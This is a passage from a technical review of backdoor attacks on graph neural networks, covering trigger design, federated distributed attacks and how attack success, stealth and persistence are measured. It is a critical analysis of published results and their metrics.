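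The DPGBA attack trains its trigger generator against a detector that tries to tell trigger features from real ones. Because realistic triggers are harder for the model to memorise, other components strengthen the link between the trigger and the target label. In *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) later tested all the attacks discussed here against outlier removal, with partly different results on PubMed.

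| Attack on PubMed | No defence, Zhang and Dai | Outliers removed, Zhang and Dai | No defence, Luo and colleagues | Outliers removed, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 30–32% | 30–32% | 29–31% | 24–30% |
| GTA | 87% | 0% | 96% | 87% |
| UGBA | 92% | 0% | 92% | 30% |
| DPGBA | – | – | 93% | 19% |

In the second test, GTA's supposedly obvious triggers mostly survived outlier removal, whereas DPGBA's did not. Luo and colleagues computed all node features with a text encoder, which changes what counts as an outlier and may explain part of the disagreement. On their other two datasets, DPGBA withstood outlier removal, with success rates of about 94%. But deleting edges between dissimilar nodes cut its success rate to 19% on one of these datasets and 0% on the other, while UGBA's stayed above 90% on all three. Resembling the data as a whole is a separate requirement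 from resembling the neighbouring node, and an attack can meet one without meeting the other.

How well fitted triggers work can also depend heavily on how the victim trains. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, Liu and Li (2025) designed triggers on a model trained with labels and tried them on models trained in other ways. On PubMed, GTA's success rate fell from 88% to 32% when the victim used contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same graph as alike. In a third setup, which adapts a pretrained network to a task with few labels, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA succeeded only 20% to 38% of the time, although that model was only 43% accurate even without an attack. This matters less in federated training, because a malicious client receives the actual model and can refit its triggers to it.

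### Does the true label stay the same?

Measuring a backdoor's success rate involves assuming that the target label is wrong for the triggered input. This is safe when the trigger is a few white pixels in the corner of an image of a digit, but a trigger in a graph may make the target label correct, depending on what the label describes.

It fails most clearly on TRIANGLES, one of the datasets in the federated experiments by Xu and colleagues. As the name suggests, the task is to count the triangles in a synthetic graph, and the ten labels stand for ten consecutive counts. The dataset has 45,000 graphs, spread evenly over the labels, with an average of 20.85 nodes and 32.74 edges, according to the slides by Xu and colleagues. A trigger a fifth of that size has about four nodes. A random subgraph with $s$ nodes and edge probability $p$ contains, on average,

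$$\binom{s}{3} p^3$$

triangles, because each set of three nodes forms a triangle only if all three of its edges are present. For four nodes and $p = 0.8$, that is 4 × 0.512, or about two. Rounding the size up to five nodes, as Zhang and colleagues would, gives about five. A four-node trigger has an 87% chance of containing at least one triangle, and in 26% of cases it is fully connected and contains four. The host graph is sparse enough that four random nodes have on average only about one edge among them, so the insertion rarely destroys as many triangles as it creates. The new edges can also complete triangles with nodes outside the trigger.

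Suppose a graph has three triangles, the trigger adds exactly two and the target label is "five". A model that counts triangles perfectly will answer five even if it has never seen poisoned data, and the experimenter will record a successful attack. With ten equally common labels, this would happen for one in nine of the graphs outside the target class, or 11%. If the target is the lowest count, the extra triangles move every graph's count further from it. A low target might therefore help explain why some success rates on TRIANGLES were below random guessing when only five of 100 clients were malicious. A global trigger made of three such pieces adds about six triangles, so graphs in the six highest classes end up with more triangles than the highest label, and no label is correct for them.

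Honest clients' correctly labeled graphs can also contain dense groups of four nodes, so training on them may directly counteract the backdoor.

Molecules raise a different problem because the triggered graph may not describe a possible molecule. NCI1, another of the datasets Xu and colleagues used, has an average of 29.87 atoms and 32.30 bonds per compound, so each atom has a little over two bonds. A trigger with a fifth of the atoms has six atoms and, at density 0.8, about 12 bonds among them. Each of these atoms then has an average of four bonds inside the trigger and nearly two more to the rest of the compound. Carbon normally forms at most four bonds, nitrogen three and oxygen two. A chemist, or software that checks these limits, would reject most such graphs. A compound that can't exist has no true label, so success on these graphs shows that a GNN can learn the attacker's rule but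 is weak evidence of a practical threat to drug discovery.

A more realistic attacker could use a group of atoms that chemists can attach to a molecule. But attaching it might change whether the compound is toxic or active against a disease, so someone would have to test the modified compound before calling the model's answer wrong.

The attacker's assumption is more plausible in fraud detection. An account is fraudulent because of what its owner has done, and a few extra transfers do not make the owner honest. But the attacker may not be able to make the required changes. On Twitter, the random method rewires 13 of the accounts that a user follows or is followed by, so the attacker would have to make strangers follow and unfollow one another. Attaching new nodes avoids this, but there may be no profile or post that a text encoder would turn into exactly the numbers the generator outputs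 as features.

### Poisoning only the text

Luo and colleagues avoid this last difficulty with an attack that edits nothing except text. They study graphs in which every node carries a document, such as citation networks where the nodes are papers with their abstracts. On a social platform, they point out, an attacker may be unable to rewire other users' connections but can post freely. Their attack, TAGBD, is designed for node classification with central training. The attacker sees the training graph but doesn't know which GNN the victim will use, and proceeds as follows:

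1. Train a substitute GNN and select the nodes it is least sure how to classify.
2. Train a generator that takes the substitute's representation of each selected node, which includes information from its neighbours, and outputs the numerical form of a new text. A decoder turns these numbers into words.
3. Replace the node's text with the result or append the result to it, and assign the target label.

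At the default budget, the attacker poisons 1% of the unlabelled training nodes. Overwriting the text succeeded on more than 99% of test nodes in all three datasets, and appending succeeded on 96% to more than 99%. Luo and colleagues also tested the generator without the neighbours' information in step 2, giving it only the node's own text. On their largest dataset, a citation network of about 169,000 papers, success fell from 99.7% to 85.5% with overwriting and from 93.2% to 76.3% with appending.

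Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes hardly weakened the attack, because defences that look for unusual edges find little to remove when every edge is genuine. Outlier removal also had little effect, except against appended text on the largest dataset, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 96% to 82%.

People can read poisoned text, unlike a rewired graph. In one example, an abstract about rule learning was replaced with a sentence that repeats "dozens of arguments for the elimination of algorithms". The new text no longer describes the paper, so a classifier loses most of its evidence for the original label, and a moderator would probably notice the text. Appending a sentence is a better test of a hidden trigger because it keeps the original abstract, but the sentence added in the same example is barely coherent. Luo and colleagues measure naturalness by how easily a language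 model predicts each word, which can favour repetitive text and does not check whether the meaning is preserved.

Their accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because the clean and poisoned models probably differed in more than the poisoning, perhaps in the test nodes or the training setup. On Cora, a small citation network, the clean model classified 78% of untouched test nodes correctly and the poisoned model 87%. On PubMed the figures were 82% and 93%. Adding mislabelled examples to 1% of the unlabelled nodes should not improve a model by this much.

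## How the success of an attack is measured

A backdoor attacker wants triggered inputs to receive the target label and everything else to look normal, so researchers report at least one number for each aim. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. The clean accuracy drop (CAD) is the accuracy that the attack costs on untouched test data. For graph classification,

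$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[f_b(x + \Delta) = y_t\right], \qquad \text{CAD} = \text{Acc}(f_c) - \text{Acc}(f_b)$$

where $f_b$ is the model trained under attack and $f_c$ is a model trained in the same way without it. The tester inserts the trigger $\Delta$ into every graph in the set $T$, and the bracket counts 1 if the model then predicts the target label $y_t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Both accuracies refer to the same untouched graphs.

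Yang and colleagues call the ASR of their federated attack "backdoor accuracy", which is easily mistaken for the backdoored model's accuracy on clean graphs.

If the clean model labels 800 of 1,000 test graphs correctly and the backdoored one 780, the clean accuracy drop (CAD) is 2 percentage points, but if all 20 additional errors are in a class with only 100 test graphs, accuracy in that class falls by 20 points. In federated training, the CAD also depends on whether the malicious clients train honestly on their original data in the comparison run or are left out of it. If two of five equally large clients are left out, the clean model has 40% less training data and will probably be less accurate, so the CAD understates the accuracy lost to the attack.

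Some papers don't report the clean accuracy drop (CAD), so readers have to calculate it. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks backdoors in federated GNNs on 13 datasets. Its three metrics include average clean accuracy under attack but not CAD.

### Which test inputs count

The ASR formula does not specify which graphs belong in $T$. Xu and colleagues use only graphs from outside the target class, whereas Yang and colleagues write that they use all testing graphs. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test graphs belong to the target class. With the trigger inserted, the model still gives all 400 the target label and also gives it to 180 of the other 600. The ASR is then 30% if $T$ excludes the target class and 58% if $T$ includes all test graphs.

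| Graphs counted | Number | Assigned the target label | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the target class | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |

The model and the trigger are the same in both rows. If the model were perfectly accurate and the trigger had no effect, the ASR would be 0% under the first rule and 40% under the second.

To convert one figure into the other, let $\pi$ be the target class's share of the test graphs and $r$ the share of those graphs that keep the target label when triggered:

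$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \pi r + (1-\pi)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{other}}$$

In the example, this is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. Including target-class graphs changes the ASR most when the attack is weak. If half of a dataset belongs to the target class and all of those graphs keep their label, an ASR of 90% on all graphs corresponds to 80% on the graphs from other classes. An ASR of 67%, the lowest that Yang and colleagues reported for a single malicious client, would correspond to 34%.

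Taken literally, "all testing graphs" includes those in the target class, but the experimenters could have filtered them out in code without mentioning it. The code would settle this, but on an early version of its GitHub page, Yang and colleagues only promised to release it "soon", so what they did remains unclear.

Excluding graphs that already belong to the target class is the better rule, because an attacker gains nothing when they keep their label. But the target label can still be correct for some of the remaining graphs, because inserting a trigger can change a graph's true label, as on TRIANGLES. COLORS-3, a synthetic dataset in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem for triggers that only rewire edges, because the task is to count a graph's green nodes and rewiring doesn't change that count.

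In node classification, the tester also has to decide how far from the trigger to count nodes. GTA, for example, targets every node its trigger can influence. Suppose a trigger can influence nodes up to two edges away, and the attacker attaches it to a node with ten neighbours. If that node and three of its neighbours switch to the target label, the ASR is 100% when the tester counts only the attached node, but 4 out of 11, or 36%, when the tester counts every node in range.

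The three neighbours may also count as errors in the clean accuracy if the tester treats them as untouched. One remedy is to measure the ASR and clean accuracy on separate nodes. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) holds back a fifth of each network for testing, plants triggers in half of that fifth to measure the ASR, and keeps the other half clean to measure accuracy. The separation is complete only if no edges connect the halves.

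### What a clean model does with the same trigger

Suppose a model trained on clean data assigns 90 of the 600 triggered graphs to the target label, some through ordinary mistakes and others because the inserted subgraph changed the prediction. The clean model's ASR is 15%, so only 15 of the backdoored model's 30 percentage points come from the poisoning.

Random guessing is a poor substitute for this baseline because a trained model doesn't choose labels at random. With two labels, a clean model that correctly classifies about 85% of the graphs outside the target class gives the target label to only about 15% of them. If the trigger doesn't disturb the clean model, an ASR of 40% means the backdoor added about 25 points, even though 40% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. With ten labels, the error can go the other way. If dense graphs are typical of the target class, the clean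 model may give that label to 45% of graphs with a dense trigger, so an ASR of 40% wouldn't show that the backdoor worked, even though it is well above the 10% expected from random guessing.

In the benchmark, Liu and colleagues report an ASR of about 14% when they put GTA's generated triggers at random positions in graphs. This result is hard to interpret because five of their six graph classification datasets have two labels, and on any of those, a fairly accurate clean model might produce roughly the same rate through its ordinary errors. The attack may have had a small effect or none.

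Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the clean-model baseline in their central experiments, but the benchmark's metrics do not include it, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues subtract such a baseline from their reported success rates. The results of Zhang and colleagues also show that poisoning made their models more likely to choose the target label even for untouched graphs, by 5 points on Bitcoin, 9 on Twitter and 12 on COLLAB. The last row below also subtracts this shift.

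| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| ASR minus the clean model's rate on triggered graphs | 27 points | 58 points | 23 points |
| The same, minus the shift on untouched graphs | 22 points | 49 points | 11 points |

The three attacks look about equally strong in the first row, but in the last row the attack on Twitter is more than four times as strong as the one on COLLAB. The correction is rough, because percentages have less room to rise as they approach 100, but it comes closer to measuring the trigger's own effect in a backdoored model.

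Where nobody has tested a clean model, the weakest attack in the same setting gives an approximate upper limit for the baseline, because poisoning towards a label is unlikely to make a model choose that label less often. Xu and colleagues measured attack success rates of 2% to 7% on TRIANGLES with five malicious clients out of 100, so a clean model would probably not have scored much higher there.

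### Which trigger the tester inserts

In a DBA, the model normally doesn't train on any graph that contains the whole global trigger. For example, if three clients each plant a complete subgraph with four nodes, in which every node connects to every other, normally no training graph contains all three subgraphs. The tester can insert one local trigger, the global trigger, or a standard shape such as a complete subgraph.

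| Trigger at test time | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| One local trigger | 4 | 6 |
| Global trigger, with the three pieces side by side | 12 | 18 |
| Complete subgraph with as many nodes as the global trigger | 12 | 66 |

Testing with one local trigger shows whether it is enough on its own, which matters if a launderer can arrange only some of the transfers. The global trigger is the attack as intended, but it also makes the largest change the attackers prepared for, so part of its advantage may come from size alone. In support of this, Yang and colleagues found that success rates fell when they shrank the global trigger.

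Testing different attacks with a standard trigger shape helps compare how they train the model. But the 12-node complete subgraph is far larger than any trigger the three clients planted, and the model may react to it simply because it is dense. The clean-model baseline also depends on the trigger, so the tester has to measure it again for each trigger.

Papers often give the trigger's size as a percentage of the average graph's size, but the same percentage can describe very different attacks. Liu and colleagues use triggers with 10% of the average number of nodes by default, and 30% for COLORS-3 and the protein dataset DD.

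| Dataset | Average nodes per graph | Default trigger size | Nodes in the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 15.69 | 10% | about 1.6 |
| NCI1 | 29.87 | 10% | about 3 |
| COLORS-3 | 61.31 | 30% | about 18 |
| DD | 284.32 | 30% | about 85 |

A trigger on AIDS, a dataset of molecules, thus has one or two nodes. Two nodes can only be joined or not joined, and every molecule with a bond already contains a joined pair. On DD, the attacker rearranges the connections among about 85 nodes. Readers don't have to calculate the trigger's size if a paper gives the number of nodes and edges and states whether they are new or replace existing ones.

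### Whose model, and an average of what

Federated training produces a model for each client as well as a global one. Liu and colleagues report one attack success rate (ASR) for malicious clients and another, the transferred ASR, for honest ones. The benchmark's formulas evaluate each client with its own weights, so the two rates can differ because of the models as well as the test data. A malicious client's weights may come straight from training on the trigger, before averaging has diluted the trigger's effect.

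This may explain part of a large gap in their results. On node classification, most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on malicious clients, but the transferred ASR they cite is 24.52%. The transferred ASR is the relevant measure for an attacker who wants an honest bank to misjudge an account.

The benchmark also averages the clients' success rates without weighting them by the number of test graphs. Suppose one malicious client's trigger works on 90 of 100 test graphs and another's works on 2 of 10. The unweighted average of 90% and 20% is 55%, but the triggers worked on 92 of the 110 graphs overall, or 84%. Both figures are defensible. They differ most when some clients are deliberately given much more data than others, as in some of the benchmark's experiments.

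Liu and colleagues ran each of their 1,725 configurations five times, which reduces the effect of chance in the starting weights and in the choice of nodes for the trigger. But if every run uses the same test graphs, the results can agree closely and still all be inaccurate. ENZYMES, another of their protein datasets, has 600 graphs. If a tester holds back a fifth of them and half of those lie outside the target class, the ASR is based on 60 graphs, each worth 1.7 points. The 95% margin of error around an ASR of 80% is then about 10 points either way, so a five-point difference between two attacks would mean little.

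An average over target labels can hide a failure. For example, an attack that succeeds 95% of the time with one label, 90% with another and 25% with a third averages 70%. The success rate depends on the label partly because models tend to misclassify inputs into large classes, so the clean-model baseline is higher when the target class is large. An attacker can usually choose the label, which is a reason to report the results for each label separately.

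The ASR also changes during training. When the server selects clients at random, the rate can rise after a round with many malicious clients and fall after a round with few. If it swings between 55% and 85%, the last round, the best round and the mean of the final ten can give quite different figures. The mean is usually the fairest, because neither the attacker nor the server can know in advance whether training will stop at a peak.

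A paper may report an average ASR without specifying what it covers. Yang, Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that existing defences leave an average ASR of more than 20%, and in their introduction that they leave at least 35% under identical settings. These figures can both be true if the averages cover different defences, attacks or datasets, but neither passage specifies them.

### How noticeable the trigger is

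If the CAD is near zero, testing on clean data won't reveal the backdoor. But someone who looks at the training data or at a triggered graph may still notice the trigger, and researchers have several ways to measure this.

The simplest measure of an attack's stealth is the number of nodes and edges that the attacker adds or changes. Fewer changes are usually harder to notice, but the count doesn't show whether they are plausible. For example, one extra bond can make a molecule impossible, whereas ten extra transfers between busy accounts might go unnoticed.

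Structural similarity compares the triggered graph with the original. DeltaCon, one such measure, first computes how strongly each node is connected to every other through paths of any length, with short paths counting most:

$$S = \left(I + \epsilon^2 D - \epsilon A\right)^{-1}$$

The matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, $D$ lists each node's number of edges on its diagonal, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. With $S$ for the original graph and $S'$ for the triggered one, the score is

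$$\text{sim} = \frac{1}{1+d}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\sqrt{s_{ij}} - \sqrt{s'_{ij}}\right)^2}$$

DeltaCon gives identical graphs a score of 1. Adding an edge between two separate parts of a network lowers the score more than adding one inside a tight group, because it opens paths between many pairs of nodes. NetSim, probably short for NetSimile, describes the surroundings of each node with a few numbers, such as how many neighbours the node has and how many of them are connected to one another, and then compares summary statistics of these numbers for the two graphs. Unlike DeltaCon, it doesn't require knowing which node in one graph corresponds to which in the other.

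Both measures are limited as evidence of stealth because they require the original graph, and a bank examining a customer's account has only the graph with the trigger in it. A high score can also mean only that the graph is large, since rewiring four nodes out of 400 leaves most of the structure intact even if those four now form a pattern found nowhere else in the data. Neither measure covers node features, where the trigger may be most obvious.

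Outlier detection is closer to what a defender could do, because it doesn't need the original for comparison. Its two standard scores are recall, the share of trigger nodes that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged nodes that are trigger nodes. On the medical citation network PubMed, Yang, Tang and colleagues attach three trigger nodes to each of 40 papers, which makes 120 trigger nodes among roughly 16,000 training nodes. A detector that flags the most unusual 3% of nodes will flag about 480. Even if it finds every trigger node, for a recall of 100%, its precision is only 25%, and the defender discards about 360 genuine papers.

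One detector may catch a trigger that another misses. Zhang and Dai removed the samples that their autoencoder reconstructed worst. Yang, Tang and colleagues also use an autoencoder, but theirs reconstructs a node's hidden features from the rest of the network, and they treat the nodes it reconstructs *best* as suspicious, because a trigger's nodes tend to be unusually predictable from one another. Their second test hides a node's features from a classifier and measures how much the predictions for the node's neighbours change. In their example on a large citation network, the first test exposes the triggers of DPGBA, an attack designed to evade outlier detection, and the second exposes those of GTA. A claim that an attack is undetected therefore means little unless the paper names the detector and states whether the attacker could prepare for it.

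All the figures should also come from the same attack. A paper that combines the best success rate from one setting with the smallest accuracy drop from another reports a result that no single attack achieved. Yang, Tang and colleagues tested attackers who adapted to their defence. These attackers could reach an ASR of 80% only by injecting many trigger nodes, which lowered clean accuracy by more than 10%. When they preserved accuracy, their ASR was at most 18.1%.

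### How long the backdoor lasts

Persistence is the ASR after the malicious clients have stopped poisoning and honest training has continued for a stated number of rounds. Suppose the ASR is 90% when they stop and 45% fifty rounds later. Suppose also that a clean model would score 15% on the same triggered graphs, so 15% is the baseline that would remain if the backdoor vanished completely. The ASR has halved, but the part above the baseline has fallen from 75 points to 30, so the backdoor has lost 60% of its effect.

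Yang and colleagues describe their federated attack as persistent, a claim that is meaningful only when the number of rounds is specified. A round in one experiment may also involve much more training than a round in another. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, fifty rounds would be a quarter of the default training for node classification and a twentieth of that for graph classification. The tester also has to decide whether the malicious clients leave the federation or stay and train honestly, because staying adds clean data that can weaken the backdoor.

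Liu and colleagues vary the "attack time", the point at which poisoning begins, from the first round to halfway through training. On most datasets, the ASR is lower when the attack starts later. This shows how much an attacker gains from more rounds of poisoning, but it does not measure persistence, because the malicious clients never stop poisoning.

A backdoor's persistence matters most when a federation keeps training its model for months or has expelled a malicious member. If the attackers poison every round through the last, no honest training follows that could weaken the backdoor before the model is used.

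### What a comparable success rate includes

A reader needs the details below to compare an ASR with one from another paper. The right-hand column gives them for the attack on 600 graphs, with invented values where the example had none.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Test inputs | 600 graphs, all from outside the target class |
| Model | The global model, averaged over the last ten rounds |
| Trigger at test time | Global trigger with 12 nodes and 18 edges, which replace the connections among existing nodes |
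| Attackers | 3 of 20 clients, each poisoning 10% of its graphs in every round |
| ASR of the backdoored model | 30% |
| ASR of a clean model with the same trigger | 15% |
| Clean accuracy | 80% without the attack and 78% with it; in the run without it, the same three clients train honestly |
| Repetition | Five runs with different test graphs, ASR between 26% and 34%; other target labels listed separately |
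| Defences | None during training or at test time |

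## Whether splitting the trigger among clients strengthens the attack

Most of the evidence that a distributed backdoor attack (DBA) beats a centralized one (CBA) on graphs comes from one group. Xu and colleagues (2022) compared the two attacks on three datasets. In their CBA, a single malicious client plants the whole global trigger. *Unveiling the Threat* (Xu, Koffas and Picek, 2024), a journal extension of that paper, added two social-network datasets and reached much the same conclusion, that the DBA is stronger than the CBA or about as strong.

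All the experiments involve graph classification. Xu and colleagues ran each one ten times, using 80% of the graphs for training and the rest for testing. In most of them, five clients shared the training graphs, each with a different mix of classes. Each local trigger was a random subgraph with an edge probability of 0.8 and a fifth as many nodes as the dataset's average graph. Each malicious client poisoned 20% of its graphs. The last two columns below follow from these settings if all five clients hold the same number of graphs.

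| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Labels | Nodes in a local trigger | Graphs poisoned per malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (chemical compounds) | 4,110 | 29.87 | 2 | 6 | about 130 |
| PROTEINS_full (proteins) | 1,113 | 39.06 | 2 | 8 | about 36 |
| TRIANGLES (synthetic) | 45,000 | 20.85 | 10 | 4 | about 1,440 |
| COLLAB (researchers' collaborators) | 5,000 | 74.49 | 3 | 15 | about 160 |
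| IMDB-BINARY (actors' co-stars) | 1,000 | 19.77 | 2 | 4 | about 32 |

They trained three kinds of GNN, which differ in how a node combines its neighbours' representations. A graph convolutional network (GCN) gives each neighbour a fixed weight that depends on how many edges the two nodes have. A graph attention network (GAT) learns these weights during training. GraphSAGE can combine neighbours' representations with one of several functions, such as the mean.

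### Success rates

With two of the five clients malicious, the DBA's attack success rate (ASR) was higher than or about equal to the CBA's on the three original datasets, except with GCN on TRIANGLES. On NCI1 with GAT, the DBA led by 17.54 percentage points, or about 72 of the roughly 410 test graphs outside the target class. That difference is too large to be an accident of which graphs were in the test set. With three malicious clients, the lead grew to 20.65 points.

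These differences are more reliable than the success rates. Xu and colleagues tested both attacks with the same global trigger, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels their shared clean-model baseline.

The results on the social networks depended on the type of GNN. With GCN and GAT, the DBA did better on both datasets. Its lead on IMDB-BINARY with GAT was typically 10 points, or about ten of the roughly 100 test graphs outside the target class. With GraphSAGE, the two attacks performed about equally. Xu and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE has more spare learning capacity, so even a single attacker can get it to learn the global trigger.

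When Xu and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients in the DBA from two to three, its success rate on COLLAB with GCN rose by around 15 points. The CBA's success rate fell notably on the social networks, especially with GCN and GraphSAGE. The CBA had one malicious client in both cases, and only its trigger changed. This global trigger combines all the local ones, so it grew from 40% to 60% of the size of an average graph, and Xu and colleagues think the model could no longer learn it properly. On the original three datasets, though, the CBA mostly did better with the larger trigger. The gap between the attacks can therefore widen because the CBA got worse as well as because the DBA got better.

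### Accuracy on clean graphs

Usually, neither attack reduced the model's clean accuracy much. The table shows the drop in percentage points, with the CBA first and the DBA second.

| Dataset | Malicious clients in the DBA | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 2 | 2.54 / 2.01 | 0.84 / 1.42 | 0.93 / 0.16 |
| NCI1 | 3 | 4.45 / 2.74 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.29 / 2.22 |
| PROTEINS_full | 2 | 1.81 / 4.06 | 0.49 / 0.46 | 2.31 / 2.82 |
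| PROTEINS_full | 3 | 2.78 / 1.30 | 0.03 / 2.65 | 2.72 / 4.59 |
| TRIANGLES | 2 | 0.01 / 1.32 | 3.71 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 4.45 |
| TRIANGLES | 3 | 0.14 / 0.30 | 5.10 / 5.84 | 3.24 / 5.74 |
| COLLAB | 2 | 2.44 / 3.46 | 1.75 / 2.27 | 2.52 / 4.40 |
| COLLAB | 3 | 3.83 / 7.37 | 9.07 / 3.16 | 1.14 / 5.09 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 2 | 3.75 / 2.89 | 1.38 / 8.06 | 4.35 / 2.97 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 3 | 1.22 / 3.58 | 0.74 / 6.72 | 2.37 / 0.61 |

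The DBA lowered accuracy more than the CBA in 20 of the 30 pairs. On the original three datasets the difference was small. With two malicious clients, the DBA lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average and the CBA by 1.8, and with three malicious clients the averages were 2.9 and 2.3. On the social networks, the DBA lowered accuracy by at least 3 points more than the CBA in only four of the twelve pairs in Xu and colleagues' figures, although they write that the difference exceeds 3 points in most cases.

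Some of the variation is probably chance. The CBA on COLLAB with GAT lowered accuracy by 1.75 points in one row and 9.07 in the other, although a single client carried out the attack both times and only the trigger size differed. IMDB-BINARY has just 200 test graphs, so a change in the result for one graph shifts accuracy by half a point.

Xu and colleagues attribute the DBA's larger accuracy drop to its use of more poisoned data. The extra poisoned data might also explain much of its higher success rate.

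### The size and density of the trigger

To see what else affects success, Xu and colleagues varied one setting at a time on TRIANGLES with GraphSAGE, where their results were most stable. Trigger size mattered most. With two malicious clients, the DBA's ASR rose from 9% to 80% when each local trigger grew from 15% to 30% of the average graph's nodes. Random guessing among ten labels would give about 10%, so the attack with the smaller trigger had no visible effect.

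Each local trigger has about three nodes, and the larger trigger has about six. This doubling raises the number of possible edges fivefold, from 3 to 15, and the expected number of edges at a density of 0.8 from 2.4 to 12. The larger trigger also contains many more triangles, which the model has to count on this dataset.

| Size of each local trigger | Nodes | Expected edges | Expected triangles | Expected triangles in both pieces |
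|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of an average graph | 3 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30% of an average graph | 6 | 12 | 10.2 | 20 |

Adding one triangle to a graph usually leaves it looking like other graphs in the dataset, but adding 20 gives it more triangles than the highest triangle count used as a label. The larger trigger is therefore easy to distinguish from clean graphs, and a network that has learned to count triangles already computes most of what it needs to recognise it. Trigger size may matter less on molecules or proteins, where the label is not a count of the shapes the trigger adds.

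Trigger density had a smaller effect. With three malicious clients, the DBA's ASR rose from 30.10% to 47.96% when the edge probability in the triggers increased from 0.5 to 0.8. The average TRIANGLES graph has a density of 0.16, and Xu and colleagues reason that a trigger closer to that value is harder to distinguish from the rest of the graph. Triangles could again partly explain the rise, since three four-node pieces contain an average of 1.5 triangles at a density of 0.5 and about six at 0.8. The CBA's ASR fluctuated only slightly, probably because averaging with four honest clients hid any effect.

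Poisoning a larger share of each malicious client's graphs also raised the ASR, but by less than enlarging the trigger did. It made the DBA easier to notice because it lowered accuracy on clean graphs, more so with three malicious clients than with two. Under the CBA, accuracy on clean graphs did not obviously drop, since most clients remained honest.

### Why one piece often works as well as the whole trigger

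On NCI1 and the two social networks, a single local trigger was about as effective as the complete, global trigger. The same was true on TRIANGLES, except with GraphSAGE. On PROTEINS_full, the global trigger worked better than any local trigger in some cases, as one might expect if splitting the trigger among clients helps.

The CBA produced the same result, which is more surprising because its malicious client planted only the complete trigger. In the image experiments by Xie and colleagues, a model trained on the complete trigger responded much less to one piece of it. To find out where this difference arises, Xu and colleagues examined the malicious client's own model on NCI1 with GraphSAGE before the server averaged it with the others. That model already responded to each piece almost as strongly as to the complete trigger, so averaging could not be the cause.

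They attribute the difference to how the trigger pieces are placed. The pieces of the image trigger were close together in a fixed arrangement, which the network could learn as one pattern. In a graph, the pieces are placed at random, so two of them may share a neighbour in one poisoned graph and be ten edges apart in the next. The network learns to respond to the structure inside each piece, because only that stays the same.

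This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the placement. A direct test would connect the pieces the same way in every poisoned graph and check whether a single piece then works less well.

Another possible reason is that the local triggers are so similar that the network doesn't have to distinguish them. On TRIANGLES, about two thirds of local triggers are fully connected or missing one edge, and two clients that draw their triggers independently get the same shape 27% of the time. Larger triggers vary more in shape, but all are dense patches, and Zhang and colleagues found that in centralized training, drawing a new random trigger for every Twitter graph barely weakened their attack.

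If the network responds to any dense patch, the malicious clients are effectively planting near-copies of one trigger. How they split the trigger would then have hardly any effect on the attack's strength, which would depend heavily on how many clients plant it.

The finding has a practical advantage for the attacker. On NCI1 with three malicious clients, inserting the global trigger means rewiring about 18 of a compound's 30 atoms, while inserting a single piece means rewiring six, which is still a drastic change to a molecule. But a launderer who needed only one piece would have to arrange far fewer transfers, and would not have to know what the other malicious clients had planted.

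### Several attackers against one

The table shows how much data each attack poisoned in these experiments and how large the global trigger was, assuming that all clients hold the same number of graphs and that each malicious client poisons 20% of its graphs.

| Clients | Malicious clients in the DBA | All training data poisoned, DBA | All training data poisoned, CBA | Global trigger as a share of an average graph's nodes |
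|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8% | 4% | 40% |
| 5 | 3 | 12% | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 4 | 8% | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | 6 | 12% | 2% | 120% |
| 20 | 8 | 8% | 1% | 160% |
| 20 | 12 | 12% | 1% | 240% |
| 100 | 5 | 1% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 100 | 20 | 4% | 0.2% | 400% |

Even in the smallest setting, the DBA poisons twice as much data as the CBA, and its malicious clients supply 40% of the averaged model instead of 20%. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the DBA poisons 20 times as much data and supplies 20 times as much of the averaged model. These differences could explain why only the CBA grew much weaker as the number of clients rose from 5 to 20, because the share of the data it poisoned fell from 4% to 1% while the DBA's share stayed the same.

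For a fair comparison with the two-client DBA, the CBA would also need two malicious clients, each planting the complete trigger. If a single malicious client instead poisoned 40% of its graphs, the CBA would match the DBA in the amount of poisoned data, but four of the five averaged models would still come from honest clients, compared with three in the DBA.

The CBA also has an advantage, because its malicious client trains on the complete trigger that the tester later inserts, while no client in the DBA does. This advantage seems small on NCI1 and COLLAB, because a single piece of the trigger worked about as well as the whole.

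Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of splitting when they gave every malicious client the same local trigger, because this test kept the number of attackers and the amount of poisoned data fixed. They report that the attack was no stronger but give no figures, so it could have been equally strong or weaker. Equal strength would mean that splitting the trigger brought no benefit. If the attack was weaker, the cause could be that the combined trigger at test time was smaller, as Xu and colleagues point out.

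The 100-client experiment shows that having many attackers doesn't guarantee success. With 20 malicious clients, the DBA reached an ASR of 20.49% with GraphSAGE but stayed below 10% with GCN and GAT. Each client had only about 360 training graphs. The malicious clients made up a fifth of the federation but poisoned just 4% of all the data, half the share poisoned when two of five clients were malicious.

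### When the trigger is larger than the graph

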